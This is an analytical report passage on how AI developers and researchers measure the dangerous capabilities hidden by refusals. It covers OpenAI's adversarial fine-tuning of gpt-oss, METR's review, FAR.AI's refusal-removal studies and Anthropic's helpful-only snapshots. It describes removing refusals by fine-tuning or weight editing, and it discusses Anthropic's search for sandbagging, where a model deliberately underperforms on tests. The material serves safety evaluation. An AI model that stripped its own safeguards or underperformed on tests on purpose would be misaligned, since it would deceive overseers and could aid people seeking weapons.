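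The explanation is plausible, although Wallace and colleagues don't give a count of failures by type. It fits o3's modest lead on tests unrelated to attacks. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 69.1% and gpt-oss 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. On Tau-Bench Retail, which tests tool use in customer service, o3 scored 70.4% and gpt-oss 67.8%.

The team also tried other ways to raise the model's performance. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, then on versions of those solutions that gpt-oss had reworded, in case the other model's style was the problem. They also had gpt-oss propose several possible next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

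Another possible explanation is that the team had the wrong training material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of real-world zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). As in biology, the model's basic tools were also a limitation. An attacker with better exercises and tools might have gained more. The study is therefore stronger evidence that refusals hid nothing on these tests than that gpt-oss couldn't be trained to hack better.

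### What repeated attempts could add

An attacker can also keep trying until something works. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, which already gives occasional successes a lot of weight. If the model solves a challenge in only one of the 16 runs, a random 12 of those runs will include the success 75% of the time.

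Retrying works best when the attacker can tell whether an attempt succeeded and when failure has few consequences. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced group could make hundreds of attempts on its own machines if it were searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. An attacker who made hundreds of attempts on a live system would find it hard to stay unnoticed.

To estimate how many attempts gpt-oss would need, they fitted this formula to its scores:

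$$\text{pass@}k = 100 \cdot \left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and (1 − p) to the power k is the chance that all k fail. If α is below 1, extra attempts help less. With an α of 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

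The caption of OpenAI's graph mentions a 50% "professional human level" and hundreds of attempts, but according to the appendix, the 367 attempts are for the 75% target. It is unclear where the 50% comes from, since OpenAI says elsewhere that it had no human baseline. The formula also implies that reaching 50% would take far fewer attempts. Cutting the share of unsolved challenges from half to a quarter requires doubling k^α, where k is the number of attempts, so reaching 50% would take 367 / 2^(1/α) attempts. That is about 184 if α is 1 and about 92 if α is 0.5.

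The curve climbs slowly partly because it averages over challenges of unequal difficulty. Suppose two sets of 100 challenges both have an average success rate of 10% per attempt. In the even set, every challenge has a 10% chance of success. In the uneven set, 10 challenges have an 80% chance, 20 have a 9% chance, 40 have a 0.5% chance, and the model can't solve the other 30.

| Attempts per challenge (invented figures) | Even set solved | Uneven set solved |
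|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 72% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 46% |
| 367 | almost 100% | 64% |

In the uneven set, the model soon solves the easy challenges, and further attempts at them add nothing. The unsolved challenges are increasingly the hard ones, so each new round of attempts solves fewer. If p is the chance of solving a challenge in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises steeply at low values of p and then flattens out, so its average over a mixture of easy and hard challenges is lower than its value for a challenge of average difficulty.

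Wallace and colleagues use α to represent correlation between attempts, as when a model keeps making the same mistake. But a mix of easy and hard problems produces the same slow climb even if every attempt is independent, so a low α could come from either. The difference matters when someone extends the curve far beyond the data, because the formula always approaches 100%, while the uneven set can never go above 70%.

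Sixteen runs per challenge are too few to distinguish a very hard challenge from an impossible one. A challenge with a 0.5% chance of success per run would produce no successes in 16 runs 92% of the time. If many of the professional challenges were beyond gpt-oss, even 367 attempts would not have been enough. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and it is better to treat it as a rough order of magnitude.

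### How much still holds for newer models

General agentic skill has improved greatly since gpt-oss came out. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, performance on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of gpt-oss, which may have been given different challenges. After this improvement, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity.

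Both of those models are closed, but open-weight models have followed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on 70 cyber tasks, some at expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's closed model from February.

Some newer models can also find the kind of flaw missing from gpt-oss's training. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

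The low scores of gpt-oss are a poor guide to what an open-weight model could do in 2026. If weak agentic skill was the main limit, ordinary progress in coding and tool use will make models better at hacking without any malicious fine-tuning. Testers also can't assume that refusals will remain irrelevant, because refusals have lowered the cyber scores of some 2026 models.

Hacking exercises might also affect a stronger model differently. gpt-oss often failed before its security knowledge became the limit. If a model manages its time and follows through on good ideas, more of its failures may come from lacking a particular technique, which specialised training could teach. But a model that had already learned those techniques in ordinary training would have less to gain. The gpt-oss experiment can't show which is more likely, so developers would need to repeat the fine-tuning on each substantially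 stronger model they plan to release.

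## How the gpt-oss results were checked and used to justify release

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Even after worst-case fine-tuning, gpt-oss stayed below High capability in biology and cybersecurity.
2. It added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.
3. So it was acceptable to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues didn't claim to settle how risky the release was. They write that OpenAI also considers likely attackers and available safeguards when it judges that risk. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed their tests and, according to OpenAI's model card, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI looked into the second premise because it planned to publish the weights and could not withdraw them later if it turned out to be wrong.

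### What METR reviewed

OpenAI sought outside comments on its fine-tuning method from METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. It gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, results from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments with their advice in mind. The reviewers had therefore commented on a trial run with a different model, and METR's later check of the gpt-oss results relied on the published paper.

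In its October 2025 account, METR describes the scope as intentionally narrow. A recommendation counted only if it would improve elicitation or add a test, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The time limit would have excluded a slow project such as a laboratory trial with novices.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, which dealt with the criteria for High capability, compared the published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considers confidential. Those criteria most needed outside scrutiny, because they were also the subject of METR's main complaint.

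METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them urgent. By its own count, OpenAI adopted eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR also reports that OpenAI's model card lists nine adopted recommendations. The difference may come from the urgent request for clear High criteria, which METR considers only partly addressed and leaves out of its total. By either count, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations. It was more willing to strengthen the model's training than to add tests.

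OpenAI's totals for all the reviewers are hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI says it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. METR counts 17 recommendations of its own, six of them urgent. That would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones, so OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled some items differently.

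Some of the advice improved the study. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, so OpenAI included results for the version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests but had no biology training. METR also urged OpenAI to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, the test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added the set of protocols with deliberate errors.

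### Where High begins

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI had judged o3 to be close to High in biology but below it, so beating experts on the other three tests was not enough for a High rating. A model that did as well as o3 on those three and also passed ProtocolQA might therefore have crossed the threshold.

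This made any error in ProtocolQA unusually important. An earlier version of the test overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The correction made gpt-oss look safer, but it applied equally to o3. On the corrected test, gpt-oss met neither of OpenAI's two human baselines. Both models also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, so the finding that gpt-oss was weak at laboratory troubleshooting no longer rests on one test.

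The choice of baseline matters more on the Tacit Knowledge test, where o3 scored above the strong individual expert but below the experts' pooled answer. METR's statement that o3 had beaten experts on three of the four tests seems to depend on using the individual expert as the baseline. o3 would have beaten the pooled answer on only two.

METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High and explain them. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. Pre-registration means writing down the criteria before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. METR suggested that a developer could update its thresholds regularly,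 as long as it showed them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3 is fairly good. The further claim that its capability was below High depends on a threshold that only OpenAI can see, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

The "worst case" also has limits. METR was not asked to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI's simulated attacker. It gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up intended no harm, an attacker who downloaded its model would benefit from retraining they could not have paid for. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless scientific training can raise dangerous capabilities, but their simulated attacker's budget doesn't cover retraining on this scale.

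### The case for marginal risk

Even if gpt-oss was below the High threshold, OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing it would give attackers something new. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way, relative to existing alternatives, and it includes closed models among those alternatives.

The approach has a strong rationale. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one does little to stop them but deprives everyone else of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, lists some of these benefits. Hospitals and firms can run an open model without sending sensitive data elsewhere, researchers can study its internal workings, and security teams can adapt it to find flaws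 in their own software. Because defenders can use the model too, releasing it can reduce some risks. Under a rule that ignored the models already available, developers would count all of the losses from withholding a model and could overstate the number of attacks prevented.

OpenAI also chose a fairly demanding comparison, basing its main claim about marginal risk on how gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models. If it had used closed models instead, it could have reported no added capability, because o3 was stronger. But a hosted model comes with monitoring and can be withdrawn, so it isn't a real substitute for a downloaded one.

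However, Wallace and colleagues based their estimate of marginal risk on test scores alone, and scores leave out part of that risk. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest open models need much more computing power to run and fine-tune, which the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI treats as a barrier to attackers with fewer resources. A smaller model with the same score as a larger one could therefore put the same help within reach of more people.

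Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that comparing marginal risk requires a shared idea of what would happen without the release, which developers find hard to establish. For gpt-oss, this baseline changed during the study when Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, which made OpenAI's decision easier to defend but did not make gpt-oss any safer.

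Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in their opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that OpenAI's approach relies on a "moving target" that is tied to the company's internal framework and has no external oversight. METR's review partly answers the complaint about oversight, but METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The moving target is a problem for any marginal comparison, even one the developer carries out well.

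### How small steps add up

Small increases from one release to the next can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on a test and that a score of 60 would be dangerous. If each new release scores four points more than the last, the fifth would reach 60.

| Release (invented figures) | Score | Gain over the best existing model | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
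| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Each of the five developers could truthfully say that its model adds only four points. If each score has a margin of error of five points either way, each developer could also say that the gain is within the noise, because the margin for the difference between two independent scores is about seven points (√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7). The fifth model would still reach the dangerous level, even though no developer could show that its model was better than the previous one.

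Comparing each release with the original model would reveal the trend much sooner. The second release is already eight points ahead of the original, which is more than the margin of error. But a fixed baseline loses some of the appeal of measuring marginal risk, because the original model is no longer the best one an attacker can get. A developer would need to compare each release with the latest models to see what it adds, and with the original to see how far the series has moved.

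Wallace and colleagues concede this point and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could bring open models to High or even Critical, the level above it, without any single obvious jump. The first premise of OpenAI's argument includes an absolute limit. In the example, a developer that refused to release any model scoring 60 would stop at the fifth model, however little that model added.

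The limit protects the public only if every developer applies a similar one. If one company releases the model that scores 60, the next can release one that scores 61 and say it adds only one point. A secret threshold makes this harder to prevent, because other developers can't adopt it and outsiders can't tell how close the latest model is to it.

Open models have become much more capable since August 2025. In OpenAI's tests, no version of gpt-oss could complete even an easy simulated intrusion unaided. A report from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A developer preparing a release now could compare its model with GLM-5.3 and accurately report a small marginal risk, even if the model were much more capable than gpt-oss.

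### Who else has run a worst-case study

OpenAI's comparison also depended on models whose developers had published no similar tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

Among the technical reports of ten widely used language models, only the gpt-oss documents covered tests of a deliberately altered model. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two of the families that OpenAI used as baselines, did not mention any such tests. Six of the ten reports mentioned leaving harmful material out of the training data. The sample covered the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that had released language models in 2025. It included each organisation's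 most downloaded model or family as of October 15, 2025.

Casper and colleagues chose the models by popularity, so the survey includes some that were well below the frontier, for which a costly worst-case study would be less urgent. It also leaves out Kimi K2, one of gpt-oss's closest rivals. The survey covers only what developers reported, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard or run a test without mentioning it.

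Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) later reviewed many more models. Their paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, covers 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for "proportional evaluation", meaning tests suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The result shows that testing suited to open models is rare, but not how many families had worst-case fine-tuning studies, since a family had to meet every criterion to pass. The review is not fully independent of the earlier survey, because Stephen Casper worked on both.

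Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" before an open-weight release, and it cites the gpt-oss study as an example. The framework also describes the staged release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework does not report any worst-case fine-tuning of GLM-5.3. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and may uncover problems, but it can't show what an attacker could train the model to do unless one of the partners tries that kind of fine-tuning.

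We have not checked the model cards of GLM-5.3, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 4 for worst-case fine-tuning, so we don't know whether their developers reported any. The statement that gpt-oss was the only known case is based on the evidence Casper and colleagues had, and may no longer be true.

The shortage has practical causes. OpenAI had its own reinforcement learning system, unpublished biology tests and a stronger model for comparison, and few other developers have all three. Even so, Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model in the same way. Casper and colleagues add that no standard procedure exists for such tests and that private developers have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models. A developer that runs a worst-case study also risks producing evidence against releasing its own model.

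More studies would help less if each developer assumed a different attacker. OpenAI specified its attacker's skills and budget, so readers can judge what its worst case leaves out. Zhang examined 12 developers' published safety policies and found that many describe attackers only in vague terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions. If one company simulates a novice working for a week and another simulates a skilled team with millions of dollars, both could report that their model stayed below a dangerous level, but the two results would mean very different things.

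## Independent tests of open models with refusals removed

Few developers have published worst-case tests of their own open-weight models, but outsiders can do part of this testing because anyone can download the weights and test a model with and without its refusals. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published results for 11 models. Removing the refusals barely changed most models' knowledge but usually made them far more likely to answer dangerous requests. Unlike OpenAI, which had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology, the FAR.AI team added no dangerous skills, so its results come closer to measuring only what refusals had hidden.

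### How the comparison worked

The main case study covers Meta's Llama 3 family, whose models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Models from one family have more in common than models from different companies, so the effect of size is easier to see. The team repeated the tests on five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

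The researchers tested each model as released and then tried to remove its refusals in two ways. One method trained the model a little further on a few dozen examples of compliance. The other edited the weights without training.

The researchers measured every version's knowledge with WMDP, the set of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They measured willingness to answer with 283 openly dangerous questions about biology, 312 about chemistry and 516 about cyber attacks. Another language model judged whether each response complied or refused, so a confident but wrong answer could count as compliance.

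The team's two accounts differ on where the dangerous questions came from. According to the paper, a language model wrote them from a list of topics. The accompanying blog post, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), says the team reworded the more dangerous WMDP biology questions as open-ended ones. If the blog post is right, the two tests cover much the same material, and a model that does well on WMDP probably has the facts needed to answer the dangerous questions. The paper is probably more reliable because it describes the process in more detail. If it is right, the two tests are less closely linked.

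The researchers ran the models themselves, so every refusal came from the weights. Refusals by hosted models can also come from filters run by the provider, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* attributes most of the refusals in its tests of AI agents to such filters.

### Why knowledge stayed the same while compliance jumped

In the clearest case, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 73% of the WMDP biology questions correctly as released and complied with almost none of the dangerous biology requests. After the researchers edited its weights, it got 74% right and complied 98% of the time. Neither method of removing refusals changed any Llama model's biology accuracy by more than one percentage point.

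Refusals hardly affect WMDP scores, because the scoring records an answer even when the model would refuse. The steady accuracy therefore shows that removing refusals neither taught the model the facts WMDP tests nor erased them. When a stripped model answers a dangerous request, the knowledge it uses was almost certainly already in the released weights.

The methods used to remove refusals support the same conclusion. In the sample training answers printed in the paper, the model agrees to help and then mostly asks follow-up questions, so the answers contain almost no technical content to learn from. Editing the weights adds no technical content. Earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, found that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities".

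Dombrowski and colleagues also suggest that Meta's safety measures reduce compliance without affecting dangerous capabilities. Their comparison can't fully establish this because it doesn't include a version of the model from before safety training. If safety training had erased some knowledge, the released model and the stripped one would both lack it, and their scores would still match.

Refusals also weakened when the training data contained only safe answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 86% of the dangerous biology requests after training on 1,000 such answers, many of them explicit refusals. The same kind of training raised the 405-billion-parameter model's compliance from 3% to 77%. A company that adapts an open model for ordinary work could therefore unintentionally publish a version with most of its refusals removed.

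### Effective dangerous capability

As a formula, the team's measure of effective dangerous capability, E, is:

$$E = A \times C$$

Each model's score is its accuracy on WMDP multiplied by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. In biology, the released 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03, and the fine-tuned version scored 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.65.

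When accuracy doesn't change, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. It can be large only if accuracy is high and the released version refused most requests.

The table gives the biology results for the Llama family, with the gaps worked out from the paper's rounded scores.

| Parameters | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, edited | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap, edited |
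|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.1) | 83% | 39% | 81% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | no result | 0.65 | no result |

### Does the gap grow with size?

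Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. The gap is wider for the largest Llama than for the smallest, but it shrinks between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters because the 70-billion-parameter models complied more often as released. This happens with both Llama 3.3, which the paper plots, and Llama 3.1, which the blog post lists, though the gap shrinks more with Llama 3.1.

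The stripped models' scores are more consistent, with larger Llama models showing higher effective dangerous capability under either removal method. Greater knowledge explains only part of this increase. From the edited model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion, accuracy rose by about a third and compliance by almost half. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the removal method working better on larger models.

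As a result, the edited 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.73, higher than the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model at 0.68, even though the larger model knew more. The larger model still refused a fifth of the requests, and the researchers had no usable edited version of it. An attacker could ask again, reword the question or try another removal method, so the remaining refusals offer little protection. Accuracy alone is probably a better guide to what a persistent attacker could get, and in biology it rose from 57% to 85% across the Llama family.

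In the Qwen family, the gap grew with model size mostly because the larger models had more refusals to remove. The released versions with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters complied with about three-quarters of the dangerous biology requests, while those with 32 billion and 72 billion complied with about a fifth. With edited weights, the gap rose from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.41 at 7 billion and 0.65 at both 32 billion and 72 billion.

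For the smallest Qwen model, the gap was negative. Its compliance fell from 74% to 51% after the researchers trained it to comply, and its biology accuracy fell by six points. A likely explanation is that the training damaged the model and the judge counted some of its poor answers as non-compliance, since training on examples of compliance is unlikely to have made it more reluctant.

### Chemistry and cybersecurity

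The pattern was similar in the other two fields. Fine-tuning raised the largest Llama's effective dangerous capability from 0.04 to 0.64 in chemistry and from 0.03 to 0.54 in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model complied with 86% of chemistry requests and 87% of cybersecurity requests, slightly more than in biology. Its scores were lower than in biology because it was less accurate, at 74% in chemistry and 62% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity questions may have been harder, so the scores don't show that the model was more dangerous in biology.

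Guessing inflates all of these scores, especially the low ones. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that answered every question at random would score about 25%. The smallest fine-tuned Llama got 35% of the cybersecurity questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't otherwise find the answer, it answered only about 13% of the questions correctly without guessing and got a quarter of the other 87% right by chance.

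In cybersecurity, the largest fine-tuned Llama scored about 2.6 times as high as the smallest on the published measure, and more than five times as high after correcting for guessing. The published measure therefore understates how much more the bigger models knew, although some of the rise in their scores came from better removal of refusals.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Neither of the FAR.AI tests requires a model to carry out a task. A model can identify the right answer and still be unable to plan an experiment, detect that it has failed and work out why. In OpenAI's biology tests, for example, gpt-oss did well on questions about tacit knowledge but worse than experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Effective dangerous capability would not reflect that weakness.

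Testing newer models on WMDP would also miss much of the progress since 2024, when Meta and Alibaba released the models in the study. The largest Llama was only three points more accurate in biology than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and no model can score above 100%. A newer model could be much better at using tools or working through a long task and still score only slightly higher on the test. The study is good evidence about where the stripped models' knowledge came from, but it can't show how dangerous a stripped model would be in 2026.

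Newer systems can do some tasks that WMDP doesn't test. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could manage initial interactions with specialised biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They recommend targeted tests of whether agents can also handle biological design. The study didn't measure how much capability refusals conceal, so it doesn't provide a newer estimate of the safety gap.

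Open-weight models have also moved closer to the best closed ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese developer Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is Moonshot's own claim and concerns software rather than biology. If it is roughly right, someone who removes the refusals from a current open model gets far more general skill than the Llama 3 models had.

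Safeguards could have improved as well. The FAR.AI team studied models with ordinary safety training, and its results might not hold for models built to resist alteration. But Dombrowski and colleagues point out that later research found the proposed tamper-resistant methods fairly brittle.

### RAND's tests of altered models

RAND also tested open-weight models for biosecurity risks and examined how easily someone could remove their safeguards. We found only an interview that RAND published about this study, not the study itself. In it, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team evaluated "a few different open-weight models" and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She says the team also found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

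Guerra doesn't name the models, describe the tests, or give any scores or costs. She also doesn't say whether the comparison with frontier models used altered or unaltered versions. So readers can't calculate a safety gap from her account or tell whether removing the safeguards damaged the models. Lee and colleagues' agent tests and the review by Paskov and colleagues, also from RAND, appear to address different questions, so readers can't get the missing figures from them.

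The interview still adds to the FAR.AI results, because Guerra describes open models close to the frontier whose safeguards were also easy to remove. This counters the objection that the models in the FAR.AI results were too weak to matter. She says "many capable actors" could get a capable model and strip it. That is a narrower claim than saying anyone could, and it is hard to know how much skill she has in mind without the study.

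Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer also loses the ability to respond to misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because it runs Claude on a closed system. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their own copies. Guerra wants safeguards that resist tampering, but she says it is unclear whether researchers will ever achieve them.

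She is more cautious about what stripped models could do. In August 2026 she told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her thresholds are probably more demanding than OpenAI's High level, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology since July 2025. In the RAND interview, she also says that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that testing the risk from beginning to end is very hard.

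Stripped models are already widespread. In May 2026, the maker of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total (published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026).

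## Helpful-only versions of closed models in biology

When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't remove the model's safety training to see what its refusals hide. Usually only the developer can make a version that doesn't refuse, and the public learns only what the developer chooses to publish. Customers can't buy that version, but its abilities still matter because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, an attacker might reach them by jailbreaking the hosted model, retraining it through a fine-tuning service the company sells, or stealing the weights.

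Anthropic has tested helpful-only versions of its models since at least Claude 3 in 2024. It called them "low-refusal" at the time and "helpful-only" in later system cards. Bowen and colleagues complained that outsiders couldn't tell how often a low-refusal model still refused.

### One score from many snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a model saved during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. For each automated CBRN test, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot.

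That is a sensible way to estimate the most the model could do, but it makes the safety gap impossible to calculate. A published score of 0.9 might come from the released model, which would mean refusals hid little, or from a helpful-only snapshot, while the released model refused and scored close to zero.

Taking the highest score also biases the result upwards. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Anthropic accepts this bias as the cautious choice, which is probably right for a safety test.

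Anthropic compared the results with two levels of danger. A model at the lower level, ASL-3, could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. A model at the higher level, CBRN-4, could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Opus 4.6 met or crossed the thresholds on all but one of the ASL-3 tests, and Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections.

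The automated tests could no longer rule out the higher level, so Anthropic relied mainly on trials with people and on probing by experts. These take too long to repeat on every snapshot, so it ran them on a helpful-only version from earlier in training. It judged from the automated scores that this version was about as capable as the released model. Some of the automated tests could still show a difference (Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test, for example), but none of them measures how well a model works with a person over several days.

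In one of the trials, experts with PhD-level training used the helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but after consulting experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The result would not have triggered the warning under either threshold. The company concluded that the model did not need the stronger ASL-4 safeguards, but warned that the margin was narrowing.

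### Where the versions can be compared

The clearest evidence of a safety gap in Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic looked for tasks on which later snapshots did much worse than earlier ones and found eight among roughly 200. On three of these, all CBRN tasks, the later safety-trained snapshots scored low because they often refused, while the helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and "scored highly".

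Anthropic gives no figures for those three tasks, so the size of the gap is unknown. More than three tasks may have a gap, because the search was for falling scores and would probably have missed any task that every safety-trained snapshot had refused from the start.

On two other CBRN tasks, scores fell even though the model rarely refused, so refusals do not explain every drop. Anthropic did not fully understand why these scores fell, but a brief investigation suggested the cause was harmless variation in the model's behaviour.

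Anthropic reviewed 1,000 transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. But where it had run a test on a helpful-only model, it sampled only that model's transcripts, so the review can't show how often the released model would have refused the same tests.

Anthropic also tried weakening Opus 4.6's internal signals for refusal while the model answered questions about laboratory protocols and cloning from LAB-Bench, the public set that includes the original version of ProtocolQA. The scores did not change significantly. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had likewise shown no hidden ability on protocol questions. Anthropic's method has the advantage of keeping the model's training and tools the same, unlike comparing snapshots. However, Anthropic kept the intervention mild to avoid garbling the answers, so it may not have removed every tendency to hold back.

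On one long virology exercise, however, Anthropic found that the final, safety-trained versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, scored higher than the helpful-only versions. Safety training is unlikely to have taught them virology. The final models may have benefited from other training that the helpful-only versions missed, or making the helpful-only versions may have damaged them. Either way, if Anthropic had tested only the helpful-only versions, it would have underestimated the models it was about to release.

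On a second virology exercise, Sonnet 4 refused part of the work. Anthropic used a helpful-only model for that part and included the result in Sonnet 4's overall score of 0.635. Because the score combines results from two models, it does not measure the performance of the model that customers used, but it is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker who got past the refusals could achieve.

### The Claude Opus 4 acquisition trial

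Anthropic ran a trial to test how much a helpful-only model could help people plan to acquire a bioweapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
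|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

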